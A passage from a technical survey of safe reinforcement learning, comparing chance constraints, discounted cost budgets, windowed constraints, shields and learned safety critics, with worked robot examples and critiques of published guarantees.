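The two problems are identical at δ = 0, but the bound does not necessarily shrink steadily as δ falls, because λ̂ also depends on δ. When Chen and colleagues trained agents to drive around obstacles, the bound was smaller at higher safety levels for a flexible policy built from 441 bell-shaped functions of position, but not for a cruder policy in a task with a single obstacle. In both tasks, they also trained agents with a range of fixed weights and measured safety as the share of runs without a collision. At the same measured safety, the agents trained on the failure probability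 generally earned more reward.

Paternain and colleagues' proof of a zero duality gap does not cover the direct constraint, and Chen and colleagues show only that the gap is at most λ̂δT/(T + 1). Recording past failures in the state would make the failure probability an ordinary expected cost again, as long as the policy can use this record and the time.

### Training on the failure probability

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters of a policy in the direction that raises its expected return. To estimate that direction, they multiply the gradient of log π(a_t | s_t) at each step by the rewards that follow. The failure probability is not a sum of rewards, so this formula does not apply to it as it stands. Chen and colleagues derive a replacement for runs that start in a safe state:

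∇P(safe) = E[ Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} G ∇log π(a_t | s_t) ],

where G is 1 if the whole run is safe and 0 otherwise. Every action, early or late, shares the outcome of the whole run.

The estimate from a single run is therefore 0 whenever the run contains an unsafe step. If an untrained agent fails on 95 percent of its runs, only one run in twenty gives it any information about safety. Chen and colleagues' second estimator replaces G with the probability that the run stays safe from step t + 1 to the end, multiplied by 1 if the run has been safe up to step t and by 0 if it has not. The expectation is the same, but a run that fails at step 80 now contributes information from the steps before the failure. The probability has to be learned, and errors in it bias the estimate. Their proof that the variance is lower leaves out the gradient of log π, and they call the claim for the full estimator "merely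 an intuition".

At δ = 0.05, a failed run raises the multiplier λ by 0.95 times the step size and a safe run lowers it by 0.05 times the step size, so λ is stable when one run in twenty fails. Chen and colleagues prove that the policies produced this way reach the required safety level on average over training if the agent comes close to the best policy for each λ. In their experiments, the agent takes only one gradient step per update, so it may not meet this condition. The guarantee also does not cover the final policy.

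In a simulated moon landing with a speed limit and a target of 95 percent safe runs, the agent using the first estimator was safe on 93.3 percent of runs, and the agent using the second was safe on 95.3 percent. An agent with a cumulative constraint was safe on 89.0 percent, with a return similar to the first agent's. Any policy that meets the strict cumulative requirement is safe on at least 95 percent of runs, so this agent either missed the requirement or trained with a looser one. A trained agent can therefore be too lax even though the cumulative constraint can be too cautious in theory.

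### Windows of several steps

The direct gradient is especially noisy in long runs. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose a constraint on windows of N + 1 consecutive states. A window is safe if all its states are safe. A run has T + 1 − N windows, and the expected number of safe windows must be at least T + 1 − N − δ, so the expected number of unsafe windows can be at most δ.

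N = 0 gives the cumulative constraint, and N = T gives the chance constraint. For every N in between, a policy that meets the constraint is safe throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof applies the union bound to windows instead of single steps.

According to Chen and Paternain, a larger N brings the problem closer to the chance constraint but makes the gradient noisier. However, the strictness of the constraint does not change steadily as N increases. The table shows the expected number of unsafe windows in a 100-step run for the two robots from the first section.

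| N | Gets stuck at step 50 on one run in a hundred | Clips the edge with probability 0.005 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (cumulative) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.81 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 3.66 |
| 99 (chance constraint) | 0.01 | 0.39 |

When N = 5, each window covers six states, so a single unsafe state in the middle of a run appears in six windows. This makes the constraint much stricter than the cumulative or chance constraint for the robot that clips the edge. The six-state window does not help the robot that gets stuck.

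The benefit of a small N must therefore come from the training signal. In Chen and Paternain's algorithm, the agent receives a bonus of λ at each step if the last N + 1 states were all safe, so it can lose up to N + 1 bonuses for one unsafe step. The multiplier still adjusts according to whether the whole run was safe.

Agents with N = 5 were tested on six simulated driving tasks of 200 steps, with a target of 95 percent safe runs. In one task, a rolling ball with N = 5 was safe on 87 percent of runs and earned a return of 380. With N = 0 it was safe on 60 percent and earned 374, and with N = T it was safe on 61 percent and earned only 3. But across all six tasks, the agents with N = 5 were safe on at most 88 percent of runs, so none of them met the constraint and the theorem's guarantee does not apply to them.

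### The agent that does nothing

A large fixed coefficient can make an agent safe by making it stand still. Suppose the delivery robot can also stay in its office, with no reward and no cost, and that it now slips at step 30 on one in a thousand runs through the corridor. At γ_c = γ_r = 0.99, the robot takes the shortcut when λ is below about 52, takes the corridor when λ is between about 52 and 7,400, and stays in the office when λ is higher.

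The joint bound from the previous section would require a λ of about 3.6 million to guarantee a failure probability of at most 5 percent over 1,000 steps. With that λ, the robot never delivers a parcel, although the corridor already has a failure probability of only 0.1 percent.

Even a coefficient that suits a trained agent can make it too cautious during training. If a beginner slips on 30 percent of its corridor runs, it scores better by staying in the office whenever λ exceeds about 17. At λ = 100, which is right for a skilled driver, the beginner may never practise enough to become skilled. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) describes the same dilemma for agents that continue learning after training on recorded data: a small multiplier does not reduce the cost enough, and a large one discourages the agent from exploring actions with high rewards.

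The usual remedy is to let the algorithm adjust λ to meet a cost budget. An agent that stands still incurs no cost, so it is under budget and λ falls until moving scores better than standing still. With a budget of 0.001, the delivery robot's λ would settle near 52, where the two routes score equally. Mestres and colleagues give some support for adapting λ. When they trained a humanoid robot to squat, a fixed penalty with the right weight matched their constrained method in safety and performance. But the right weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance.

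Adaptation can continue after training. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), λ starts at 0 in each deployment and changes after every episode in proportion to the difference between the actual cost and the budget. The designer does not have to choose λ for each task, but the agent has no penalty on cost during its first episode. This may be acceptable when the risk is exceeding a speed limit, but not when a robot could fall down a staircase.

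An adaptive multiplier can also swing between the two extremes. According to *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the exact best response to a fixed policy is a λ of 0 if the policy's mean cost is under budget and the largest permitted λ if it is over. Updating λ in small steps softens this jump but makes the starting value matter more. In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, a poor starting value led to significant violations and slower convergence.

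The budget can also be too strict. At a budget of 0.0005, the delivery robot can take the corridor on only 68 percent of its runs and must stay in the office on the rest. At a budget of 0, the multiplier λ can never fall, because the cost is never below the budget. Every slip during training therefore raises λ permanently, even if the robot later learns to avoid it. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023), Lagrangian methods failed to reach a reasonable reward when the cost limit was 0 instead of the usual 25. The paper attributes this to unstable training. A multiplier that can only rise may have contributed to that instability.

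## What discounted costs cannot guarantee

A designer who knows the horizon can match the cost discount to it. If the horizon is unknown, no single discount, not even 0.9999, guarantees in every environment that the policy with the lowest discounted cost return is also the least likely to fail.

### Two doors

Suppose a robot must leave its room by one of two doors. The left door leads to a ramp, where the robot falls at step 1 with probability 0.1 and is otherwise safe forever. The right door leads to a gallery with a loose floor, where it falls with a small constant probability h at every step from step 1 on. A fall ends the run. For any positive h, a robot in the gallery will eventually fall with probability 1, so the left door is safer.

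The discounted cost return is 0.1γ_c for the left door and γ_c h/(1 − γ_c(1 − h)) for the right. The right door has the lower return whenever

h < 0.1(1 − γ_c)/(1 − 0.1γ_c).

This limit is 0.0011 at γ_c = 0.99 and 0.000011 at γ_c = 0.9999. Raising γ_c shrinks the range of hazards that reverse the ranking, but some remain at any γ_c below 1.

A designer who knows the floor plan but not h cannot fix this by changing the bounded rewards and penalties for each state and action, or by choosing a different discount below 1. If h is 0, the gallery is safe, so the right door must have the higher return by some margin. A tiny increase in h barely changes that return, because the fall will almost certainly come too late to matter after discounting. For a small enough positive h, the right door therefore still has the higher return, even though its probability of eventual failure has jumped from 0 to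 1.

### The formal result

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines what an exact representation would have to achieve. A translation takes the states, actions, starting state and requirement, but not the transition probabilities, which the agent has yet to learn. It returns a new objective, such as rewards with a discount. Every policy that is optimal for the new objective must also be optimal for the original requirement, whatever the transition probabilities are.

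Discounted rewards cannot represent every requirement in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "always avoid obstacles" or "visit the charger again and again". This holds even if the rewards depend on past events through a finite memory.

They then let the designer change the decision process too, for example by adding states, as long as a simulator of the original process is enough to simulate the new one. They prove that no such conversion of safety (never entering an unsafe state) or reachability (eventually entering a target state) to discounted rewards is robust. A conversion is robust if a policy that is nearly optimal for the new rewards is also nearly optimal for the original requirement. Robustness matters because a learning algorithm usually finds only a nearly optimal policy.

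For discounted rewards, some algorithms will, with high probability, output only a limited number of clearly suboptimal policies during training. The limit depends on the number of states and actions and on the required accuracy, but not on the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues also prove that no algorithm has such a guarantee for safety. The two doors suggest why. After a million steps in the gallery without a fall, a robot still cannot tell whether h is 0 or 10⁻⁸, and the right choice of door depends on which it is.

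### A discount close enough to 1

These results concern unknown environments. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) cites the impossibility result and adds a positive one for environments with a known model. The agent sees only part of the state, as when a robot sees the colour of a floor tile but not its position. An unsafe state gives a reward of −1 and ends the run, so the discounted return is −J_c. According to Proposition 1, for every problem, safety threshold α and tolerance ε, there is a discount below 1 at which a policy with 1 − J_c above α stays safe forever with probability above α − ε.

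The size of the error shows what this discount depends on. Since a first failure at step τ adds only γ_c^τ to J_c, J_c understates it by 1 − γ_c^τ, which is at most τ(1 − γ_c). Averaging over all runs, with safe runs counting as 0, gives

P(ever failing) − J_c ≤ (1 − γ_c) E[ τ; the run fails ].

A discount is therefore close enough to 1 if 1 − γ_c is at most ε divided by this expectation. In the gallery, the expectation is 1/h. For a tolerance of 0.05, this means a discount of 0.99995 is enough when h is 0.001, and 0.99999995 is enough when h is 0.000001. The designer would need to know how late failures occur to choose the discount, but this is usually part of what the agent has to learn.

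The proof of Proposition 1 also takes the limit for one fixed policy at a time. A finite environment has only finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state, so one discount can cover all of them. No single discount can cover every policy of an agent with memory, because such an agent can count steps and delay an unsafe action. For example, a robot beside a staircase can either wait or jump. At γ_c = 0.95, a policy that jumps at step 45 has a J_c of 0.099, so it passes a threshold of α = 0.9 even though the robot never survives. For any higher discount, a policy that waits long enough before jumping also passes.

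In their experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues keep their planning program's default discount of 0.95, which gives a failure at step 100 a weight of 0.006. They acknowledge that they did not calculate the resulting tolerance and that tasks with longer horizons may be more sensitive to the choice of discount.

The method's safety guarantee does not depend on the discount, because a separate program, a model checker, calculates the undiscounted failure probability of each proposed controller and rejects the controller if that probability is too high. A poor discount can therefore prevent the method from finding a controller, but cannot make it accept an unsafe one. In grid tasks with a safety threshold of 0.5, the method found a controller for all five 5 × 5 grids but for none of the five 20 × 20 grids, while a competing tool succeeded on four of the larger grids. The low discount may have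 contributed to the method's failures, but the experiments did not vary it.

### Different discounts for reward and cost

A designer might raise only the cost discount, so that late failures count while the reward estimates stay easy to learn. This changes the form of the optimal policy. Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz studied constrained problems with two different discounts, both below 1, in finite environments. According to Geibel and Wysotzki's summary of their result, some optimal policy has an initial phase, up to a step n, in which it may randomise and may act differently in the same state at different times. From step n on, it is stationary and deterministic, so it always takes the same action in the same state. When the discounts are equal and the starting state is fixed, no initial phase is necessary, and with one constraint, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state,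 between two actions.

The initial phase arises because the weight of cost relative to reward, λ(γ_c/γ_r)^t, changes over time. Suppose a robot can hurry at any step, which earns 1 unit of reward but carries a 1 percent chance of entering an unsafe state, from which it recovers immediately. With γ_r = 0.9, γ_c = 0.99 and λ = 20, the expected penalty for hurrying at step t equals 0.2 × 1.1^t units of reward at that step. This penalty first exceeds 1 at step 17, so the best policy hurries at steps 0 through 16 and never again.

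If the cost discount is lower than the reward discount, the weight of cost relative to reward shrinks over time, so the agent is careful at first and reckless later. Whichever discount is lower, one criterion eventually outweighs the other so heavily that the other only breaks ties, and the policy stops changing. Randomising before then lets the agent use exactly its whole cost budget.

Geibel and Wysotzki could not use Feinberg and Shwartz's algorithm, because their risk has no discount and their tank task has continuous states. They also wanted stationary deterministic policies, which are predictable and efficient to learn. In each state, their rule estimates the reward return and risk of every action as if the run started there, then picks the action with the best weighted sum. The robot in the example therefore always hurries, because the rule counts the penalty as 0.2 at every step.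 Measured from the actual start, always hurrying has a weighted score of 10 − 20 = −10, while never hurrying scores 0 and the best policy scores about 5.2.

In this example the rule settles on a policy. It may not when the robot's actions affect which states it visits next, because an action that looks best from a later state may be a poor choice from an earlier one. The earlier state's action then changes, and if the robot can return from the later state to the earlier one, the values of both change again. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore expected that learning might oscillate when γ_r is below γ_c, since the optimal policy is generally not of the type they search for. They conjectured that learning would converge, perhaps to a suboptimal policy, if the robot can never return to a state. The algorithm still settled on a policy in their grid world, which allows returns.

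Setting γ_c equal to γ_r turns the weighted sum into an ordinary return, and in a finite environment learning then converges for any fixed weight. But the agent then minimises discounted risk instead of the failure probability. This can give the wrong result in the algorithm's first step, which finds the policy with the lowest risk to see whether any policy meets the limit. Suppose the robot with the two doors has a permitted risk of 0.15, and h is 0.001. At a common discount of 0.9, the discounted risk is 0.09 for the left door and 0.009 for the right, so the agent picks the right door. The undiscounted check that Geibel and Wysotzki recommend would reject this policy, because its true risk is 1. The algorithm would then find no policy that meets the limit, although the left door does, with a risk of 0.1.

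### Undiscounted risk with recursive constraints

Planning methods commonly leave costs undiscounted. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) argue for minimising the true total cost and warn that discounting can prevent an agent from reaching its goal. Their agent takes a special termination action at the goal and incurs no further cost, so the total stays finite if the agent can reach the goal.

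Learning can still be unstable when the risk is undiscounted. In *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021) look for a deterministic policy that takes the best safe action in every state. The natural rule picks the action with the highest reward return among those whose failure probability is within the limit, or the least risky action if none is.

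This rule never settles in the following example. A robot in the first state has a failure state on its left and a second state on its right, and the goal is beyond the second state. The robot moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.7 and in the opposite direction otherwise. From the second state, it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns to the first state. Every step gives a reward of −1, so the robot has a reason to go left and end the run quickly, even by failing. The permitted failure probability is 0.85.

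If the robot chooses left once and right from then on, it fails with probability 0.82. This is within the limit, so the rule switches the policy to left. But a robot that always chooses left fails with probability 0.89, so the rule switches the policy back to right. This cycle repeats forever because the rule tests the effect of changing the action once, but then changes it on every visit.

Lee and colleagues break the cycle by extending the horizon one step at a time. They first estimate each action's probability of failing within one step, which does not depend on what the robot does afterwards. For two steps, they assume the robot follows the one-step policy after its first action, and they continue this way up to N steps. Once an action's estimate exceeds the limit, the algorithm excludes it at all longer horizons. In the example, the estimates for going left are 0.70 for one and two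 steps, 0.847 for three and four, and 0.878 for five. The algorithm therefore excludes left at the fifth horizon, and the robot goes right, with a failure probability of 0.59. Since the set of permitted actions is finite and can only shrink, it must eventually stop changing.

The method replaces the discount with a finite horizon N and assumes a finite environment whose transition probabilities are known or learned. The horizon must be long enough for the danger to appear. In the gallery with h = 0.001 and a limit of 0.15, N must be at least 163, and this minimum grows as h shrinks. To save computation, Lee and colleagues reuse the estimate from the previous horizon, which they expect will typically overstate the risk. The result can also be stricter than necessary. Here the robot ends up well below its limit because a stationary deterministic policy can only have a failure probability of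 0.59 or 0.89.

### Discounting only at selected events

*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) offers another solution, which keeps a discount but applies it only at certain events. The agent's task is to visit particular states, such as a charger, again and again. In the paper's example, one action always leads to a loop with a charger at every second step. A second action leads with probability α to a charger that the agent visits at every step, and otherwise to a dead end.

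With a reward of 1 per visit and an ordinary discount γ, the risky second action has the higher return if α is above 1/(1 + γ). The agent therefore chooses it when α is above 0.67 at γ = 0.5, and when α is above 0.503 at γ = 0.99. A discount closer to 1 makes this mistake more likely because it gives more weight to how often the agent visits the charger in the long run.

Under eventual discounting, the weight shrinks by a factor of γ after each visit to a selected state and stays the same at all other steps. An infinite series of visits is then worth 1/(1 − γ), however far apart they are. A run with only k visits is worth (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). Voloshin and colleagues prove that, for every policy,

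| (1 − γ)V − P(success) | ≤ O log(1/γ),

where V is the return and O is the expected number of visits on unsuccessful runs. The best policy under eventual discounting therefore falls short of the highest possible success probability by at most 2 log(1/γ) times the largest O of any policy. The designer no longer needs to know how long success takes, but needs a limit on the number of visits before a run fails for good.

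For safety, the selected states are the unsafe ones, and each visit has a cost of 1. If the agent can never leave an unsafe state, every failed run has infinitely many visits and every safe run has none. O is then 0, so (1 − γ)V equals the failure probability for any γ between 0 and 1. If the agent can recover, a failed run with k unsafe visits counts as 1 − γ^k, which is close to 1 when γ is small. A small γ is better here because it makes repeated visits matter less.

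No discount applies before the first failure, so the problem of the robot circling a safe room returns: several sets of risk estimates are consistent with the learning update. Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, prove that the estimates for a fixed policy still converge to the correct values if they all start at zero. Every n + 1 sweeps multiply their bound on the error by

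1 − (1 − γ)p^n,

where p is the smallest positive transition probability and n is the number of undiscounted states from which the agent can still reach a selected state. With γ = 0.9, p = 0.1 and n = 5, the bound takes about 28 million sweeps to fall to one percent.

Convergence can be much faster than this worst case, but it still depends on the unknown hazard. In the gallery, the estimated risk after k sweeps is 1 − (1 − h)^k. Coming within one percent of the true value takes about 4,600 sweeps when h is one in a thousand, and 4.6 million when h is one in a million. Eventual discounting removes the error caused by the discount, but it takes longer to learn about rare dangers.

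### Eventual discounting in a safety shield

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses eventual discounting to train a backup policy that minimises the probability of failure. A separate task policy maximises discounted reward. At each step t, a shield calculates the probability of failure if the robot takes the task policy's action once and then follows the backup policy. If this probability is not below a step budget ε_t, the robot takes the backup action instead. Reward and risk can therefore have different discounts without being combined in a weighted sum.

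The shield checks each departure separately, as in the left-right example, but the step budgets account for repeated departures. Theorem 1 in *RECREG* bounds the total failure probability by ε if the backup policy's risk at the start is below ε and the step budgets add up to at most ε. For a run of T steps, each budget can be ε/T. For an endless run, the budgets can shrink in proportion to 1/(t + 1)². The shield then becomes stricter over time, unlike an ordinary discount, which becomes more lenient.

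The two conditions of the theorem are not quite sufficient, because the starting risk and the risk added at later steps can each stay within ε while their sum exceeds it. Take ε = 0.05 and T = 1,000, so that each step budget ε_t is 0.00005. Suppose the robot has an unavoidable 4 percent risk at its first step, and the backup policy is safe after that. At each of the other 999 steps, the task policy chooses an action with a risk of 0.00004, which the shield permits. The total failure probability is then 7.8 percent. Each permitted action adds at most ε_t to the expected risk of the backup policy, so the total never exceeds the starting risk plus the sum of the step budgets. To keep the total within ε, the designer has to subtract the starting risk from ε before dividing the rest among the steps.

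When the transition probabilities are unknown, Goodall and Belardinelli assume a finite horizon H*. If an action's risk of ever leading to failure is at least ε_t, then its risk of doing so within H* steps must also be at least ε_t. Thomas and colleagues similarly assume that failure follows an unsafe action within H steps. In the gallery with a step budget of 0.00005, H* must be about 50 steps if h is one in a million, but about 50,000 if h is one in a billion.

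They suggest raising H* until the agent is as safe as required. But if the agent has to learn a model of its environment first, their guarantee requires it to try every action in every state a number of times that grows with (H*/ε_t)² and with the number of states. For H* = 50 and a step budget ε_t of 0.00005, (H*/ε_t)² alone is a trillion.

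## Guarantees that rest on a learned safety critic

A robot that works from camera images cannot try every action in every state thousands of times. It usually relies on a neural network, called a safety critic, to estimate the discounted probability of failure for a given state and action. The robot then refuses actions whose estimate exceeds a threshold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) uses such a critic to block multi-step routines, such as driving past a school during school hours. Any guarantee for such a method depends on the critic's discount, the threshold and the accuracy of the network.

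### The update

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) pairs a task policy with a backup, as *RECREG* does. The backup is a recovery policy trained to minimise the critic's risk estimate, Q. It chooses the action instead if Q for the task policy's action is above a threshold ε. Q estimates the risk of the two policies combined, because the recovery policy may also choose later actions.

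The critic learns from the update

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ_c E[ Q(s′, a′) ],

where c is the cost of the present state s, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action taken there. An ordinary cost critic uses c + γ_c E[Q(s′, a′)]. The two differ only when c = 1, where the factor (1 − c) removes everything that follows the first unsafe state. If all current estimates lie between 0 and 1, the right side is exactly 1 in an unsafe state and at most γ_c in a safe one, so the new estimates also lie between 0 and 1. They converge to E[γ_c^τ], which is the probability of failing by the random deadline.

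The ordinary critic adds cost at every time step the robot spends in an unsafe state. If the robot hangs over the top step forever, the critic's value is 1/(1 − γ_c), or 100 at γ_c = 0.99. An action with a 0.2 percent chance of getting the robot stuck there at the next time step then has a value of 0.198 and fails a threshold of 0.1, although the risk is tiny. With the factor (1 − c), the action's value is 0.00198, so it passes.

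Suppose γ_c = 0.9 and a robot is on safe floor near the staircase, with a current estimate of 0.20 for driving forward. It drives forward and is still safe. In the new state, the policy drives forward or turns with equal probability, and the estimates for these actions are 0.60 and 0.10. Their average is 0.35, so the target is 0 + 1 × 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315. A training step that closes a tenth of the gap raises the estimate from 0.20 to 0.2115. If a wheel had already been over the edge, the target would have been 1, whatever the network predicted for the next state.

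### How far ahead a threshold sees

Each update carries the risk back by one step and multiplies it by γ_c. A failure that happens k steps ahead with probability p therefore appears as pγ_c^k, and the threshold catches it only if this exceeds ε. That is the case for

k < ln(p/ε) / ln(1/γ_c).

The table gives the largest such k for ε = 0.1.

| Cost discount γ_c | Certain failure | Failure with probability 0.5 | Failure with probability 0.2 |
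|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 steps | 4 steps | 1 step |
| 0.9 | 21 steps | 15 steps | 6 steps |
| 0.99 | 229 steps | 160 steps | 68 steps |

Late detection does no harm if the robot can still escape. The critic in *Recovery RL* already accounts for a rescue by the recovery policy, so its horizon only has to reach from the point of no return to the failure. Suppose a fast robot is bound to hit a wall 30 steps after it passes its last chance to brake. At γ_c = 0.9, the action that passes this point has a value of about 0.04, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so the action is allowed. The estimate rises above 0.1 when the wall is 21 steps away, but by then no action can prevent the collision. If the braking distance were 15 steps, the same settings would block the action.

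A designer can account for later failures by multiplying the threshold ε by γ_c^T, the same factor as for a budget. For T = 100 and γ_c = 0.9, this gives a threshold of 0.0000027, so the robot would refuse any action with a three-in-a-million chance of immediate failure. A neural network is unlikely to estimate risks that precisely. At γ_c = 0.99 the threshold is 0.037, which is far more practical.

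The problem arises because a single number mixes how likely a failure is with how soon it comes. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, separate the two by simulating 512 runs in a learned model before each action. Each violation has cost C, so a violation within H steps adds at least γ_c^(H−1) C to the run's discounted cost. Any run with a lower total is safe for H steps, so the share of such runs estimates the undiscounted probability of staying safe for that long. The agent keeps its proposed action if about 99 percent of the runs are safe.

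This argument no longer holds when they extend the horizon from 15 simulated steps to 30 by adding a critic's estimate at the end of each run. The estimate averages over possible continuations. If a run ends in a state with a 90 percent chance of failure soon, the critic adds about 0.9C. This is below the limit of 0.97C for 30 steps at their discount of 0.999, so the run counts as safe.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), the critic predicts safety over a fixed horizon with an added safety margin, so the designer directly chooses the number of steps it looks ahead.

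### A guarantee with an exact critic

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train the critic in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulation, and then use it to protect the robot while it learns a harder task. They mask the policy, which means that they set the probability of every action with Q at or above ε to zero and rescale the rest. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

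1. The critic is exact for every state and action the robot experiences.
2. Any transition into an unsafe state has a probability of either 0 or more than ε.
3. The training data for the critic cover all states and actions that occur later.
4. Every safe state has an action that leads to another safe state with positive probability.

According to the theorem, every policy the robot uses during the new task then has a discounted failure probability below ε. If the critic is exact for the masked policy itself, this follows almost immediately, because every permitted action has a Q-value below ε and so their average does too.

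The discounted result shows only that the probability of failure in the first T steps is at most ε/γ_c^T. At the default settings used by Srinivasan and colleagues, γ_c = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, this bound exceeds 1 from step 7 on and so gives no guarantee, while an episode of their walking robot lasts 500 steps. They nevertheless describe Q as an estimate of the true probability of failure and conclude that masking limits that probability.

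A robot can in fact satisfy all four assumptions and still be almost certain to fail. Suppose it crosses a wet patch every ten steps and falls there with probability 0.12. It could always stop before the patch instead. With the default settings, crossing has a value of

Q = 0.7 × 0.12 / (1 − 0.88 × 0.7¹⁰) = 0.086,

so the mask permits it every time. Over 500 steps the robot crosses 50 patches and falls with probability 0.998.

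The example also shows an error in the proof, which relies on the mask to remove every action that could lead directly to an unsafe state. By the second assumption, such an action fails with a probability above ε, but the critic discounts the failure by one step, so Q may be as low as γ_cε and the mask may not remove the action. The assumption should require a probability above ε/γ_c, which is 0.143 here. With this correction, the robot never enters an unsafe state over any horizon, as long as it always has a permitted action. This guarantee is much stronger than the theorem's, and it only requires the critic to predict failures one step ahead.

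The fourth assumption does not ensure that a permitted action exists. For example, a robot might slide down a slope for four steps and then have a 50 percent chance of falling at the bottom, whatever it does. Entering the slope has a value of 0.35 × 0.7⁴ = 0.084, so the mask allows it. One step later every action has a value of 0.12, and the mask forbids them all. The algorithm then takes the least risky action, and the robot falls on half of its runs. The theorem would need the further assumption that every reachable state has an action with a Q below ε.

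The guarantee can also fail when the policy changes. Suppose that in pre-training the robot almost always waited after crossing a single wet patch, which gives the crossing a value of about 0.084. If the new policy crosses such a patch at every step, the old critic still permits each crossing. The discounted failure probability is then 0.22, more than twice the guaranteed limit, and the robot falls within 20 steps with probability 0.92. The corrected second assumption would also exclude this case. Without it, the designer has to retrain the critic for each new policy.

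Even when corrected, the second assumption excludes ordinary noise, such as a robot slipping with probability 0.01 near the edge. Without this assumption, small risks can accumulate, as they can under a discounted budget. At γ_c = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, the threshold permits a constant failure probability of up to 0.048 per step. At that maximum, failure within 500 steps is practically certain.

Srinivasan and colleagues say that they do not rely on these assumptions in their experiments, where the walking robot failed far less often than such worst cases allow. They also depart from the theory when they train the critic. Early in training, it rejected most safe actions, so they compute its targets as if the robot would follow the unmasked policy from then on. The critic therefore estimates the risk of a policy that the robot does not use. That policy is usually riskier than the one it does use,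 so the critic tends to overestimate the robot's risk. They choose γ_c and ε for each task during pre-training, since trying out values in the real task would be unsafe.

### Overestimating risk on purpose

An inexact critic is most dangerous where it underestimates risk, because training steers the policy toward actions that look both rewarding and safe. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) therefore train the critic to overestimate risk. They add a term to its training loss, weighted by α, that raises the risk estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the stored data.

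If the critic is a table with a separate entry for each action, minimising this loss shifts each entry by

α × (probability under the policy / share in the data − 1).

Suppose α is 0.05 and the policy takes the shortcut with probability 0.6, but only 20 percent of the data comes from the shortcut. The critic then overestimates the shortcut's risk by 0.1. The policy takes the corridor with probability 0.4, and the other 80 percent of the data comes from there, so the critic underestimates the corridor's risk by 0.025. The average estimate over the policy's choices is 0.05 too high, but the estimate for a single action can still be too low.

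After each training round, the threshold becomes (1 − γ) times the difference between the permitted failure probability χ and the failure rate just measured. For χ = 0.03, a measured rate of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this gives 0.0002. A threshold this low catches a failure that is sure to happen up to 847 steps ahead, but it also blocks an action with a 0.03 percent chance of immediate failure. A critic that overestimates by 0.001 would block an action that carries no risk.

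Theorem 1 bounds the failure probability of the policy after each update. With ν for the largest permitted change between successive policies (they write δ), it states that, with high probability,

V_C(new policy) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2ν) γ ε_C/(1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and Δ is the average overestimate of how much the new policy's actions add to the risk. The last term accounts for the change in policy, which can take the robot to states about which the old data contain little information. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to measure this change. In that term, ε_C is the largest average change in risk that the new policy's actions cause in any state.

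The overestimate has to outweigh this last term, which is large when γ is close to 1. For γ = 0.99, ν = 0.01 and a modest ε_C of 0.1, it is 140, in a bound on a probability. Bharadhwaj and colleagues cannot know ε_C in advance, so they assume its highest possible value, 2. To bring the bound down to χ, Δ must then exceed

2√(2ν) γ/(1 − γ) + (1 − γ)ζ,

which is at least 28 with these numbers. But they cap the critic's values at 1, so Δ cannot exceed 2. The condition is attainable only if ν is below about 0.00005, which means that each update may change the policy only very slightly. Small updates create another difficulty, because their formula for a sufficient α divides by the difference between successive policies. The smaller that difference is, the larger α has to be.

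The discount also weakens the result. The paper defines V_C as the undiscounted probability of failing during an episode, but the proof uses an inequality for discounted returns, so it bounds only the discounted probability. Even if the extra terms cancelled and the discounted probability were 0.03, the implied bound on the true probability at γ = 0.99 would exceed 1 after 348 steps, and the paper's episodes last 500 steps. The proof also assumes that every action the robot takes has an estimated failure probability below the threshold, but the robot samples up to 100 actions and, if none qualifies, takes the one with the lowest estimate. No action qualifies when the measured failure rate is above χ, because the threshold is then negative.

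Caution slows learning, because the robot avoids unfamiliar actions even when they are safe. A second theorem limits the loss of reward after a given number of updates. The safety constraint adds a term proportional to the average multiplier λ over training, with a factor K of at most

(1 − χ) + 4√(2ν) γ/(1 − γ)².

Bharadhwaj and colleagues correctly note that a stricter χ raises K and so slows convergence. But for γ = 0.99 and ν = 0.01, the second part is 5,600, so lowering χ from 0.03 to 0 barely changes K. The multiplier is a more likely cause of the slower learning they observed at strict settings. Their argument that the added term is harmless relies on λ strictly decreasing during training, but λ rises whenever the estimated risk exceeds the limit. If λ settles at a positive value, the added term never disappears.

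The agents also failed at χ = 0, mainly early in training. An agent that learns about danger only from a failure signal has to fail a few times before its critic can predict failure, whatever the values of α, ε and γ.

### Discounting safety instead of failure

Two methods from 2026 define the value in terms of safety. The discounted safety value of Li and colleagues, the probability of no violation by the random deadline, has the update

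Q_h(s, a) = (1 − γ_c)g + γ_c g E[ Q_h(s′, a′) ],

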